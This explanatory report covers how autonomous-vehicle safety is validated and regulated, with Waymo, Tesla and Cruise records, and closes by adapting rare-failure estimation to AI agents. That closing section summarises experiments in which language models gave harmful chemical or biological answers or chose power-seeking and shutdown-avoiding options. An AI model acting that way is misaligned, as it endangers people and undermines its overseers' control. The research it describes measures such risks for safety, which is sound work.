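Waymo decides for itself whether its system is ready to release. According to an account it published in 2020, specialists review the evidence and senior executives on a safety board settle the most important questions. These people know the system better than any outsider, but they work for a company that loses money when a release is late. An outside reviewer with access to the same evidence would be a useful check.

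Outside audits have so far examined narrower subjects. Waymo reported in 2025 that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance, in which staff advise a car when its software has trouble with a situation, and its work with police and fire services. Such audits can show that a company has sensible procedures and follows them, but they do not test whether the predicted crash rate is right.

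### How practitioners decide

Other companies publish much less, so interviews are one of the few ways to learn how they decide. *In the Driver's Seat* reports interviews of about an hour each with nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries. Besides the coverage measures, mileage targets and human benchmarks described earlier, the practitioners mentioned several less formal influences.

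Two people said they relied partly on engineering experience when it was unclear whether they had tested enough. Two others said that time and resources affected how much they tested. A schedule can be a reason to stop testing, but it is not evidence of whether the car is safe. If a deadline ends a test campaign early, the safety case should record which tests were not done.

Two practitioners described waiting until the company had collected enough driving data and the car's behaviour had stayed consistent as the miles increased. This is sensible for common situations, but a car can behave consistently for a million miles because it has not yet encountered an event it handles badly. One of the two stressed how hard it is to know when there is enough road data.

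The practitioners knew many ways to add scenarios, including mining road data and generating new combinations with AI, but none reported an established method for deciding when the scenarios were comprehensive or realistic enough. They also reported no generally effective way to decide what was "safe enough" overall. One practitioner, who already organised evidence with goal structuring notation, still found that question difficult because it involves ethical and legal judgement as well as engineering.

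Nine practitioners are too few to show how common any of these practices are. The researchers already knew seven of the nine or had worked with their companies, and they did not inspect test records to confirm the practitioners' accounts. But the finding that there is no method for judging scenarios is more convincing than the rest, because it agrees with the review of published research described earlier, which listed coverage targets as an open question.

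### What the UN rules require

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum voted for two similar sets of rules. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a separate treaty, whose members include the United States. Each member decides how much of a global regulation to bring into its own law, and can give written notice that it will not adopt one, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

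Published dates for Regulation 185's entry into force conflict. UN News expected it about a month after the vote, but the United Nations (2026) still described the regulation as a draft in its formal notice to governments on 30 July. Governments have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of the treaty's members do so. Otherwise it would be adopted and enter into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027. A country can accept the regulation but notify the UN that it will not apply it from that date.

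Under both sets of rules, an automated car must be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers can interpret "competent and careful" in different ways. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) proposes that each manufacturer explain how it applies the phrase, either with a model of a reference driver or with a standard for how the car should behave.

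The American consumer group Consumer Reports (2026) objects that a hypothetical driver is not a sufficient standard without objective criteria. This is a serious problem because small choices in how the driver is modelled matter. One manufacturer might assume that a careful driver starts to brake after 0.75 seconds, and another might assume 1.5. If the car is closing on another at 40 km/h, the driver who reacts later gets more than 8 metres closer before braking. A car could match that driver and still hit a vehicle that the quicker-reacting driver would have avoided.

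The rules are more detailed about scenario coverage. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the main paragraphs of Regulation 185. The manufacturer has to cover three kinds of situation:

- nominal situations, meaning ordinary driving;
- critical situations, in which the car must act promptly to avoid or reduce a crash;
- failure situations, in which a fault prevents the system from driving normally.

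Its plans must state the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage" (ODD stands for operational design domain). The assessor then judges whether simulation, track tests and road tests together provide enough coverage to support the safety case.

The regulation requires a coverage target, but the manufacturer chooses it. A grid of test conditions that omits rain can reach 100% coverage without a single wet test, so the assessor has to question the grid as well as the percentage.

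Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, and some of its claims go further than the paragraphs it quotes. It writes that under the regulation "miles driven is not evidence". That statement isn't in the quoted paragraphs, which include real-world testing among the three sources of evidence. It would be more accurate to say that mileage alone does not show which conditions the car has encountered. Foretellix also calls coverage a pass/fail criterion. Poor coverage can cause a safety case to fail, but the wording is "reasonable coverage", so whether a manufacturer passes depends on the assessor's judgement.

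### Checking the manufacturer's evidence

A manufacturer that relies on simulation must show that its simulator is credible, and can use the new standard ISO/PAS 34506 to do so. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft global regulation, explains that authorities would judge whether the test environments were suitable and could demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* adds that no single validation method is sufficient. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a billion failure-free simulated miles did nothing to rule out failures that the simulator could not reproduce.

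The assessor can also run confirmatory tests. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a proposal to clarify this part of Regulation 185, would let assessors choose scenarios based on the system's design, its operating domain and the claims in the safety case. They could test inside the domain, at its edge or outside it. For example, an assessor could let a car approved only for dry roads drive into artificial rain, to see whether it recognises the change and stops safely. The tests could also take place in simulation if the simulator is suitable for them.

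Confirmatory tests are good at exposing false claims about how the car behaves, but an assessor can't run nearly enough of them to confirm a low crash rate. For that, the assessor has to rely on the manufacturer's much larger body of evidence and check how the manufacturer produced it.

This is why the rules also require an audit of the manufacturer's safety management system, the procedures it uses to find, assess and control risks throughout the car's life. An auditor might trace one fault from the test records through the company, checking who investigated it, which scenarios the engineers added and whether they retested the repair. After release, the car must record safety-relevant data, and the manufacturer must notify the authorities promptly of critical events and report periodically on wider trends.

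Governments are still correcting the rules. According to summaries on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, a British paper from September 2026 lists requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching instructions for assessors, and instructions that match no requirement. Two assessors could fill such gaps differently and reach different verdicts on the same car. Japan has proposed examining whether cars driven by a single AI model, from camera image to steering command, need separate rules. Investigators may be unable to find out why such a model made a mistake, and the manufacturer would then struggle to show that it had fixed the cause.

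### Europe, the United Kingdom and the United States

The legal regimes differ mainly in who checks the evidence before release. In all of them, most of the numbers concern particular manoeuvres or vehicle parts, and no regime sets a required amount of testing.

| Rules | Who decides before release | What they set as a number | What they leave to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | An approval authority | Some technical thresholds | The crash rate, the coverage target and how to model a careful driver |
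| European Union | An approval authority | When a car must avoid a cut-in crash, and the top speed for automated valet parking | The manufacturer's safety target and whether its scenarios are sufficient |
| United Kingdom | The government | No crash rate in the Act | Whether the car drives safely and legally |
| United States (federal) | The manufacturer, unless it needs an exemption | Limits for vehicle parts such as brakes and lights | Whether the automated driving is safe enough |

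Numbers in the UN rules can look more important than they are. UNECE's *ADS*, a set of amendments to the global regulation, confirms a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s² in an annex, but that threshold does not limit how often the car may crash. According to UNECE, China is writing a national regulation based on the UN draft, with more detailed provisions.

In the European Union, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Since 2022 the EU has allowed driverless vehicles only in small series, with at most 1,500 registrations of each type per year. The cap limits how many people a bad approval can harm, but it also means the manufacturer collects road evidence more slowly. In March 2026 the European Commission began to lift the cap, starting with automated valet parking, for which it also added a list of tests.

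Those tests are unusually specific. In one, the tester puts an obstacle in the car's path behind a curve, then near the top of a ramp, then in the middle of a parking space, and checks that the car stops each time. The obstacle represents the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, and the manufacturer specifies that size. If the manufacturer chose a dummy the size of a ten-year-old, a car could pass the listed tests without anyone finding out whether it stops for a toddler. The authority can prevent this by adding its own conditions, and the regulation separately requires the car to avoid every road user in its path.

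The United Kingdom regulates self-driving vehicles under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government planned to bring fully into force in the second half of 2027. The government authorises vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally, and a named company takes responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. The Act requires safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. A car could meet the first aim and miss the second, for example if its hesitant driving led other people to overtake dangerously. Testing the car by itself would not reveal this, so the government also needs crash data from the roads where the car operates.

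In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. These standards cover parts such as brakes, lights and mirrors, but not how well an automated system drives. A manufacturer can therefore add automated driving to a compliant car without federal approval of the software. NHTSA can investigate and order a recall if the car turns out to be dangerous, and states can require permits.

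A vehicle without ordinary controls needs an exemption from some of the standards. In July 2026 NHTSA granted Amazon-owned Zoox the first such exemption for a commercial robotaxi service. According to the law firm Hunton, it covers parts of eight standards, including those for windscreen wipers, rear visibility and brakes. It also lets NHTSA issue operational authorisations that can expand as the technology matures. This gives the agency more control over Zoox than over a company whose driverless cars have steering wheels, even though a steering wheel doesn't affect how well the software detects pedestrians.

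Consumer Reports warns that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" if the United States adopts them without independent assessment. It wants NHTSA to evaluate the safety cases itself or require outside experts to review them. An assessor could find a gap such as the one in the cut-in case before anyone was hurt. The argument for self-certification is that companies can release improvements without waiting for an authority, and that the threat of recalls gives them a reason to be careful, but a recall comes after the danger has appeared on the road.

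NHTSA has also started to prepare performance standards for automated driving. It is funding a consortium called ASCEND, which has $5 million and three years to gather data for them, so standards based on its full results are unlikely before the middle of 2029. The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and testing, and is accepting comments until July 2027.

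## Releasing in stages and checking the prediction on the road

Even a good safety case leaves some doubt about the crash rate, so developers usually start with a small fleet and expand it as they gather evidence from operation. This approach, called staged release, limits the harm if the safety case is wrong and provides the road miles that the developer could not get beforehand.

### Sizing a stage

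The developer decides how many serious crashes it is willing to risk in the next stage, then divides that number by the upper confidence bound on the crash rate. The robotaxi developer has driven five million miles without a crash, which gives a bound of 6 serious crashes per 10 million miles. If it tolerates an expected 0.1 serious crashes, the next stage is

0.1 / 0.0000006 ≈ 167,000 miles

Twenty cars driving 150 miles a day would cover that distance in eight weeks. The developer would expect 0.1 crashes in that time only if the true rate were as high as the bound. If the cars meet the target of one serious-injury crash per 43 million miles, the developer should expect about 0.004.

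A clean stage lowers the bound only slightly, and the next stage can be 172,000 miles. Each stage adds a thirtieth of the clean miles so far, so the developer needs about 21 stages to double its total. The rule is cautious, but a company that followed it would take a very long time to build a large service.

### How clean miles permit a larger stage

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes a method that also uses what engineers know about the system before release. The developer shows that a mishap is unlikely during a limited period, rather than that the car will be safe for its whole life. If that period passes without a mishap, the record supports operating for a longer period or with a larger fleet.

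*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies the same reasoning to airliners. The Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights by then, while flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000. No one can infer from 1,000 flights that an aircraft type will complete 62 million safely, but at first regulators need confidence only in about six months of flying by a few aircraft.

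A simplified calculation shows how much faster this can be. Assume the developer is 90% confident that its car is so good that it will practically never have a serious crash. The other 10% is the chance that the car has some unknown, higher crash rate. After five million clean miles, the developer wants to drive another five million. The chance of a serious crash in that stage is

(1 − θ) × a × (1 − b) / (θ + (1 − θ) × a)

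where θ is the 90% confidence, a is the chance that a bad car would have survived the first five million miles, and b is the chance that it would survive the next five million.

The developer doesn't know how often the bad car would crash, so it uses the crash rate that gives the highest answer. A terrible car would almost certainly have crashed already, and a slightly imperfect one would probably get through the next stage too. The worst case is in between, at about one serious crash per 7 million miles. At that rate, the car has a 49% chance of driving each five million miles without a serious crash, and the formula gives 2.6%.

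The result is the same whenever a stage doubles the clean mileage, whatever the starting point, but it depends heavily on the developer's initial confidence:

| Initial confidence that the car is practically free of serious crashes | Highest chance of a serious crash when the clean mileage doubles |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 2.6% |
| 80% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 17% |

Six doublings would take the developer from 5 million miles to 320 million. Under the first rule, the same growth would take about 127 stages. The calculation ignores the small risk that the good car will have a serious crash, which is reasonable at first but not in the later stages. A car 100 times safer than a human driver has a 0.2% chance of a serious crash in 5 million miles, but about a 7% chance in 160 million.

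The remaining doubt about a developer's claimed mishap rate usually matters more than the rate itself. Strigini (2025) considers a system with a claimed mishap probability of one in 10 million per mission. If there is a 10% chance that the claim is wrong and the true figure is one in 100, the average probability is about one in 1,000. He recommends preparing a backup claim. If other evidence shows that the probability is at most one in 10,000 even when the main claim is wrong, the average falls to about one in 100,000. A backup claim is most useful in the first stages of release, when the developer has few incident-free miles to rule out an unsafe car.

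These calculations assume that the next stage resembles the previous ones. If the developer adds a city instead of more cars, the old miles are weaker evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which an assessor starts with 80% confidence that a vehicle meets its target and 90% confidence that it is no worse in the new setting than in the old one. After 200 clean scenarios in the new setting alone, the assessor's confidence that the vehicle meets its target is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises it to about 89.9%, and further scenarios from the old setting add little. A developer with an excellent record in Phoenix would therefore still need a small first stage in another city.

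### When to pause

The developer should decide before each stage which events would make it pause or withdraw the cars. If it waits until after a crash, it will be tempted to treat the crash as an exception. For the robotaxi service, the triggers might be:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| One serious crash that the car caused or should have avoided | Stop driverless operation until engineers understand the cause |
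| 16 police-reported crashes within 6 million miles | Stop expanding and investigate |
| A known fault recurs after a repair | Stop driving in the conditions that cause it |
| Something happens that the safety case ruled out | Stop expanding and correct the safety case |
| Several cars block the same road | Limit the number of cars in that area |

The number 16 comes from the target of one police-reported crash per 600,000 miles. A car that just meets the target would average 10 crashes in 6 million miles, and would reach 16 by chance about 5% of the time. A car with twice the target rate would reach 16 about 84% of the time. Lowering the trigger to 14 would catch 93% of such cars, but would raise the false alarm rate from about 5% to 14%.

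A serious crash also undermines the argument for growth. In the simplified calculation, it rules out the possibility that the car is practically crash-free, so the developer can't just keep adding to its previous mileage. The developer has to find the cause and make a new case for growth, including a discount for any change to the software.

A pause can cover only part of a service. According to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, Waymo recalled its software and temporarily suspended service in 2026 after a car encountered a flooded road in San Antonio. It also paused motorway rides across the United States while it improved how the cars handle roadworks.

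Triggers work only if the records contain enough detail. Suppose a car's safety monitor applies the brakes and no crash follows. As Salako and Muhammad point out, the safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, so the car must save its sensor readings, software version and driving conditions. Without these records, a developer might count needless braking as a success or overlook a fault that occurs only at certain speeds.

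### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes the largest record of driverless operation, covering 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes on ordinary streets, excluding motorways, with a benchmark for human drivers. The benchmark uses police-reported crashes in the same areas and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. For injury crashes, the benchmark also includes an estimate of unreported crashes.

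The table converts Waymo's percentages into approximate numbers of crashes. The ranges are rough calculations that treat the human rate as exact, so they understate the uncertainty.

| Severity | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

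These reductions are far too large to be due to chance, and they persisted as the fleet grew. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* cites an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles, in which Waymo had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The methods have changed since then, but a similar result after 38 times as many miles suggests that expansion did not make the cars much more dangerous.

Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists, which suggests that the good average does not hide a shift of risk onto pedestrians. The reduction was smaller for rear-end collisions, at 48%. These collisions, which include cases where another driver hit the Waymo from behind, made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

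Results for individual cities are less certain. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious crashes over 8.6 million miles, which it reports as a 100% reduction. But human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

Waymo has an interest in these results, but it has made the crash lists and mileage public and published the method in peer-reviewed journals, so others can repeat the analysis. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the results do not show that Waymo is 95% safer than a careful driver. They also combine many versions of the software. Because they compare Waymo with human drivers rather than with the crash rate its simulations predicted, outsiders still cannot tell how accurate those predictions were.

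### An independent check

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examines Waymo's crashes over about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The preprint was written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers.

Because automated-vehicle companies had to report even trivial contacts, the researchers read each incident's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Across all companies, they answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of 736 incidents. They counted the "maybe" cases as reportable, which made the automated cars look slightly worse.

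Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). For injury crashes, the reduction was 81% (68% to 89%). Part of the injury difference is because about half of the Waymos that crashed were empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury.

Smaller groups of crashes give much weaker evidence. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but Waymo had only two crashes there. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, based on three crashes, with a confidence interval from 62% lower to 270% higher. Waymo's later figures cover more miles and are more favourable for both Austin and cyclists.

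The study is good evidence that Waymo's advantage does not depend on the company's own way of counting. IIHS president David Harkey concluded in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The result does not extend to other companies or to places where Waymo has not driven.

### Deaths are still too rare to compare

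Waymo says that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, and it does not report fatal crashes separately. The IIHS study found no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, but human drivers would have been in only about one over that distance.

At the human rate in the IIHS study, a fleet would be in about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo's serious category, which includes deaths, contains about three crashes. If two of those were fatal, Waymo's rate would be a third of the human rate. But a fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time, so the result would narrowly miss the usual 95% standard. Waymo may be able to make the comparison soon, but showing that its newest software has a low death rate will take much longer.

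### Tesla's mileage claims

In its safety report for the third quarter of 2025, Tesla claimed that drivers using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, had one crash per 6.4 million miles, about a ninth of the US average rate of one per 700,000 miles. Tesla's figure isn't comparable with Waymo's record.

A human driver is supposed to supervise Autopilot and take over when necessary, so the figure describes the two working together and cannot show how often Autopilot would crash alone. Drivers also use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, and Teslas are newer than the average car.

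The definition of a crash matters too. Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint deployed. On the streets in the IIHS study, human-driven vehicles had about four police-reported crashes per million miles. In Waymo's similar benchmark, they had about one crash per million miles in which their own airbags deployed. Comparing an ordinary human driver's airbag crashes with an identical driver's police-reported crashes would therefore make the first driver look almost four times as safe.

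Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin would allow a better comparison, but Tesla has published too little information about it. According to *Waymo vs. Mensch*, in the German car magazine auto motor und sport, federal records listed 14 crashes by February 2026, and Tesla often withheld the descriptions as confidential. To turn that count into a crash rate, researchers need to know how many miles the cars drove. They also need to know how many of those miles had a Tesla employee on board. Teoh and colleagues recommend that regulators require every company to report its mileage by month and place, and to list driverless and supervised miles separately.

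### What road use revealed

Some of the most important problems on the road hardly affected crash rates. For each problem, it helps to ask whether the gap was in the scenario catalogue, the simulator, the safety target or the response to a known fault.

In the autumn of 2025, the Austin school district counted 19 occasions on which a Waymo illegally passed a stopped school bus. At least five came after Waymo had updated its software to prevent this. The company issued a recall in December, and the district then reported more violations. Public accounts don't establish whether Waymo had tested these situations or how its simulator handled them, so we don't know what originally went wrong. But Waymo's response to the known fault clearly failed, because its cars kept passing stopped buses after the first repair. Waymo could have kept its cars off the roads near schools while children were boarding,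 until it had shown that a repair worked.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 customers and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests arrived at once that replies were late and some cars stopped in the road. Waymo had introduced these checks when its fleet was much smaller. This failure is closest to a gap in the scenario catalogue, because it appears only in a scenario that includes the whole fleet and its support staff. Waymo did not say in its explanation whether it had tested such a scenario.

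After the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic near the Golden Gate Bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported dozens of them, while SlashGear reported about a dozen. Some ran out of power and had to wait for tow trucks. Waymo told Gazetteer SF (*Take me Waymo, I'm home*) that unplanned road closures had contributed.

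Barmann (2026), in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, attributes the traffic to the huge number of private cars as well as to Waymo. Uber blamed Waymos for several obstructions in a letter, but Uber is a competitor. None of these accounts describes what Waymo had tested, so we cannot tell from them whether the catalogue or the simulator was at fault. The target must still cover more than crashes, because an injury-crash rate would not capture an evening like this one, when cars blocked streets for hours but ABC7 reported no injuries.

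The gridlock came less than seven months after the power cut but had different causes, so it does not prove that Waymo's earlier repair failed. San Francisco's mayor later asked California for robotaxi standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco.

By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had recorded 55 cases that year of robotaxis interfering with its work, for example by stopping in front of fire engines. A safety target based only on crashes misses this problem, since a death caused by a delayed ambulance does not appear in the car's crash record. Developers have known about the problem since at least 2023, so they should set a separate limit on interference with emergency crews.

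In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car pulled towards the kerb, dragging the woman underneath. The known failure was in the car's response after the collision, but it is unclear whether Cruise's scenario catalogue included anything similar. A test that ends at first contact cannot reveal this fault, so testers should let such scenarios run until the car is stationary and rescuers can reach everyone.

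Cruise estimated in its recall that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about five million miles without a driver, so a clean record before the crash would have been weak evidence that the fault did not exist. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash, partly because officials believed the company had not been open about the dragging. Staged release depends on openness because regulators cannot decide whether the next stage is safe if they don't know what happened in the last one.

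### When the whole fleet fails at once

The power cut shows how a fleet can fail even when every car passes its own tests. If 1,000 cars each need two minutes of remote help every eight hours, about four staff are busy on average, so a team of 20 is ample. If a power cut means each car needs that help every five minutes, the fleet needs 400 staff. Testing one car at a dark junction would never reveal this, because a single car always gets help immediately.

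Cars can also get in each other's way. Traffic can usually get around one stopped car, but 30 stopped on the same street can trap one another and everyone else. A faulty update or a lost network connection can also affect every car within minutes.

Crash rates per mile miss these failures for two reasons. First, a stationary car adds almost no miles and may not crash, so a hundred cars can block a district all evening without affecting the rate. Second, a larger fleet accumulates miles faster but doesn't encounter city-wide events any more often, so a thousand cars driving through the same power cut still count as only one test. The zero-failure formula requires about 30 power cuts without a blockage to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one power cut in ten will cause a blockage.

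A developer cannot wait for 30 power cuts, but it can simulate the whole fleet, with realistic limits on staff, charging and mobile networks, and rehearse with real cars and the city's emergency services. It can also send each software update to a small part of the fleet first. The acceptance criterion should include both an average over all miles and a limit for the worst day, such as the longest time the cars may block an emergency route.

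### Is the public the test subject?

The main moral objection to staged release is that it uses the public to finish the testing. Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi, but people on the street bear part of the risk without having agreed to it, while the company receives much of the benefit.

The usual reply is Kalra and Groves's point that delay also leads to deaths. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of American state road-safety offices, complains that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless but accept human drivers' record. Waymo's figures suggest that pausing a fleet with its record for a month would lead to about four more crashes with serious injuries, if the fleet drives 20 million miles a month and people would drive those miles instead.

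This is a strong argument against stopping a fleet with a long, good record over a minor fault, but it is much weaker for a new system. Over the 167,000 miles of the first stage, human drivers would be expected to have about 0.035 serious crashes at Waymo's benchmark rate, so even a perfect car could prevent no more than that. If the car is as bad as the bound allows, the developer has accepted an expected 0.1 serious crashes. The first stage is mainly useful for what the developer learns from it, and a small fleet is enough for that.

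People on the street cannot consent individually, but a city can act on their behalf by requiring the company to publish its mileage and incidents, agree on the triggers in advance, and let someone outside the company check whether any trigger has been reached.

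## Adapting the procedure to general-purpose AI agents

A language model is a program trained on text to predict what comes next. Developers turn one into an agent by connecting it to tools, so it can edit files, run programs or make payments as well as write answers. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its customer records. The developer wants to know how often the agent will delete records without being asked.

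Much of the procedure for cars also works for AI agents. The developer can define the failure, set a maximum rate before testing, reserve some tests for the final check and release the agent to a few users first. The zero-failure formula also applies. If the agent completes 10,000 test tasks without a wrong deletion, the upper confidence bound is 3 failures per 10,000 tasks. That rate would still allow 300,000 failures in a billion uses.

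Software can realistically reach a billion uses. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) considers a future in which more than a billion people run agents at the same time, where even a one-in-a-billion failure would happen often. To show that an agent fails at most once per billion uses on average, the developer would need 3 billion tests without a failure. At one minute per test, running them on a thousand machines would take almost six years.

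### What is different about agents

A carmaker can exclude icy roads from the operating domain, and the car can check for ice. A general-purpose agent accepts whatever its users type, so its developer has no comparable list of operating conditions from which to build a catalogue.

Users also change what they ask for. If 1% of requests involve deleting something when the agent is released, and 10% do once people trust it, wrong deletions per use could rise tenfold without any change to the software. Some users also try to make the agent misbehave and can keep rewording a request until it works, whereas few drivers deliberately look for a self-driving car's weak points.

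The harm from one failure varies enormously. A wrong deletion might remove a duplicate address or a hospital's patient records. Vehicle crashes vary too, but police already grade them on a rough scale of death, injury and property damage. An agent's developer has to write its own scale and set a limit for each level, and will have the least data about the worst level.

There is also no agreed human benchmark. Nobody records how many files office workers handle or how often they delete the wrong one. Even if somebody did, an agent might do a week's work in an hour, so the same failure rate per task could cause far more harm per day.

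A developer can reduce all of these problems by narrowing the agent's job. If the agent can only issue refunds of up to $50 for one shop, the developer can list most of the situations it will meet, cap the loss from each mistake, and compare the agent's performance with that of the shop's own staff. The evidence would support deploying the agent only for that job.

### Forecasting the worst queries

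Even if the tests resemble real use, there are far fewer tests than real uses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures in a large deployment from a much smaller test. Most of these researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they tested.

A language model can answer the same query differently each time. Jones and colleagues therefore measured each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that passes an ordinary test by producing a safe answer might still produce a harmful answer once in every 1,000 attempts.

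Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. It is roughly the highest probability a developer should expect among n queries. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that for many kinds of data

−ln(−ln Q(n)) = A + B ln n

when n is large. The researchers estimated A and B from the ten highest probabilities in the test, then extended the line to larger values of n.

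Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The highest elicitation probability is 1% and the tenth highest is 0.1%, so Q(1,000) is about 1% and Q(100) about 0.1%. The value of −ln Q has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. If it falls by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the forecasts are:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (measured) | 1% |
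| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% |

A developer who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would probably see no failures. But according to the forecast, one query among 100,000 will fail about once in every eight attempts.

The forecast is sensitive to the few values it uses. If the highest probability in the test had been 0.5% instead of 1%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 4.4%. The researchers fitted the line to ten values, which makes the forecast less sensitive to any one value than in this two-point example.

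### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. The researchers calculated the probability that each of four Claude models would give a particular harmful answer to each query. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they fitted a simpler curve, the log-normal, to all the test results instead of only the highest ones.

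The table converts their average errors, which they measured on a logarithmic scale, into factors.

| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 times | 250 times |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 6 to 7 times | 2,000 to 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 20 times | 320 times |

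The extreme-value method is clearly better, but its average error, a factor of 50, is large. For the highest probability, 72% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If that share and the average describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Because many of the probabilities were tiny, these errors averaged less than two percentage points in absolute terms. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal.

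Another experiment is closer to what an agent does. The researchers generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions for a model, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant. They asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as gaining power or avoiding being switched off. Forecasts of the highest probability of the model choosing that option were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The error was 14 points when no instructions in the test had made the model favour the misaligned option, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

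The researchers tested forecasts for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would be a millionfold extrapolation, about a thousand times larger than any they tried. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so the results do not show what happens when users change their requests or adversaries adapt.

### Later work on rare failures

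*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) extends the approach by forecasting the chance that at least one deployment query will exceed a chosen level of risk. If one query in 10,000 is that risky, a deployment of 10,000 queries has a 63% chance of including at least one. The experiment used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries, with 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases assigned to evaluation and the rest to deployment. The deployment set was therefore only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, which made the forecast much easier than those Jones and colleagues attempted.

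Other researchers have adapted the methods used to estimate crash rates. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* uses importance sampling, drawing answers from an altered model that fails more often. As with cars, the estimate can be badly wrong if the altered model rarely produces a kind of failure that matters. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use a method similar to splitting. They repeatedly shift computing time towards partly written answers that seem to be heading for a failure, judging by the model's internal activity. They report that this is more efficient and reliable than plain sampling on both small and large models.

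An estimate for one prompt doesn't show how often users will send prompts like it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses this by estimating how often prompts from a stated distribution make a model use extreme amounts of computing resources. It tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two frontier models, which are among the most capable available. It also notes that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how common a behaviour is among realistic prompts, is too coarse for sufficiently rare behaviours.

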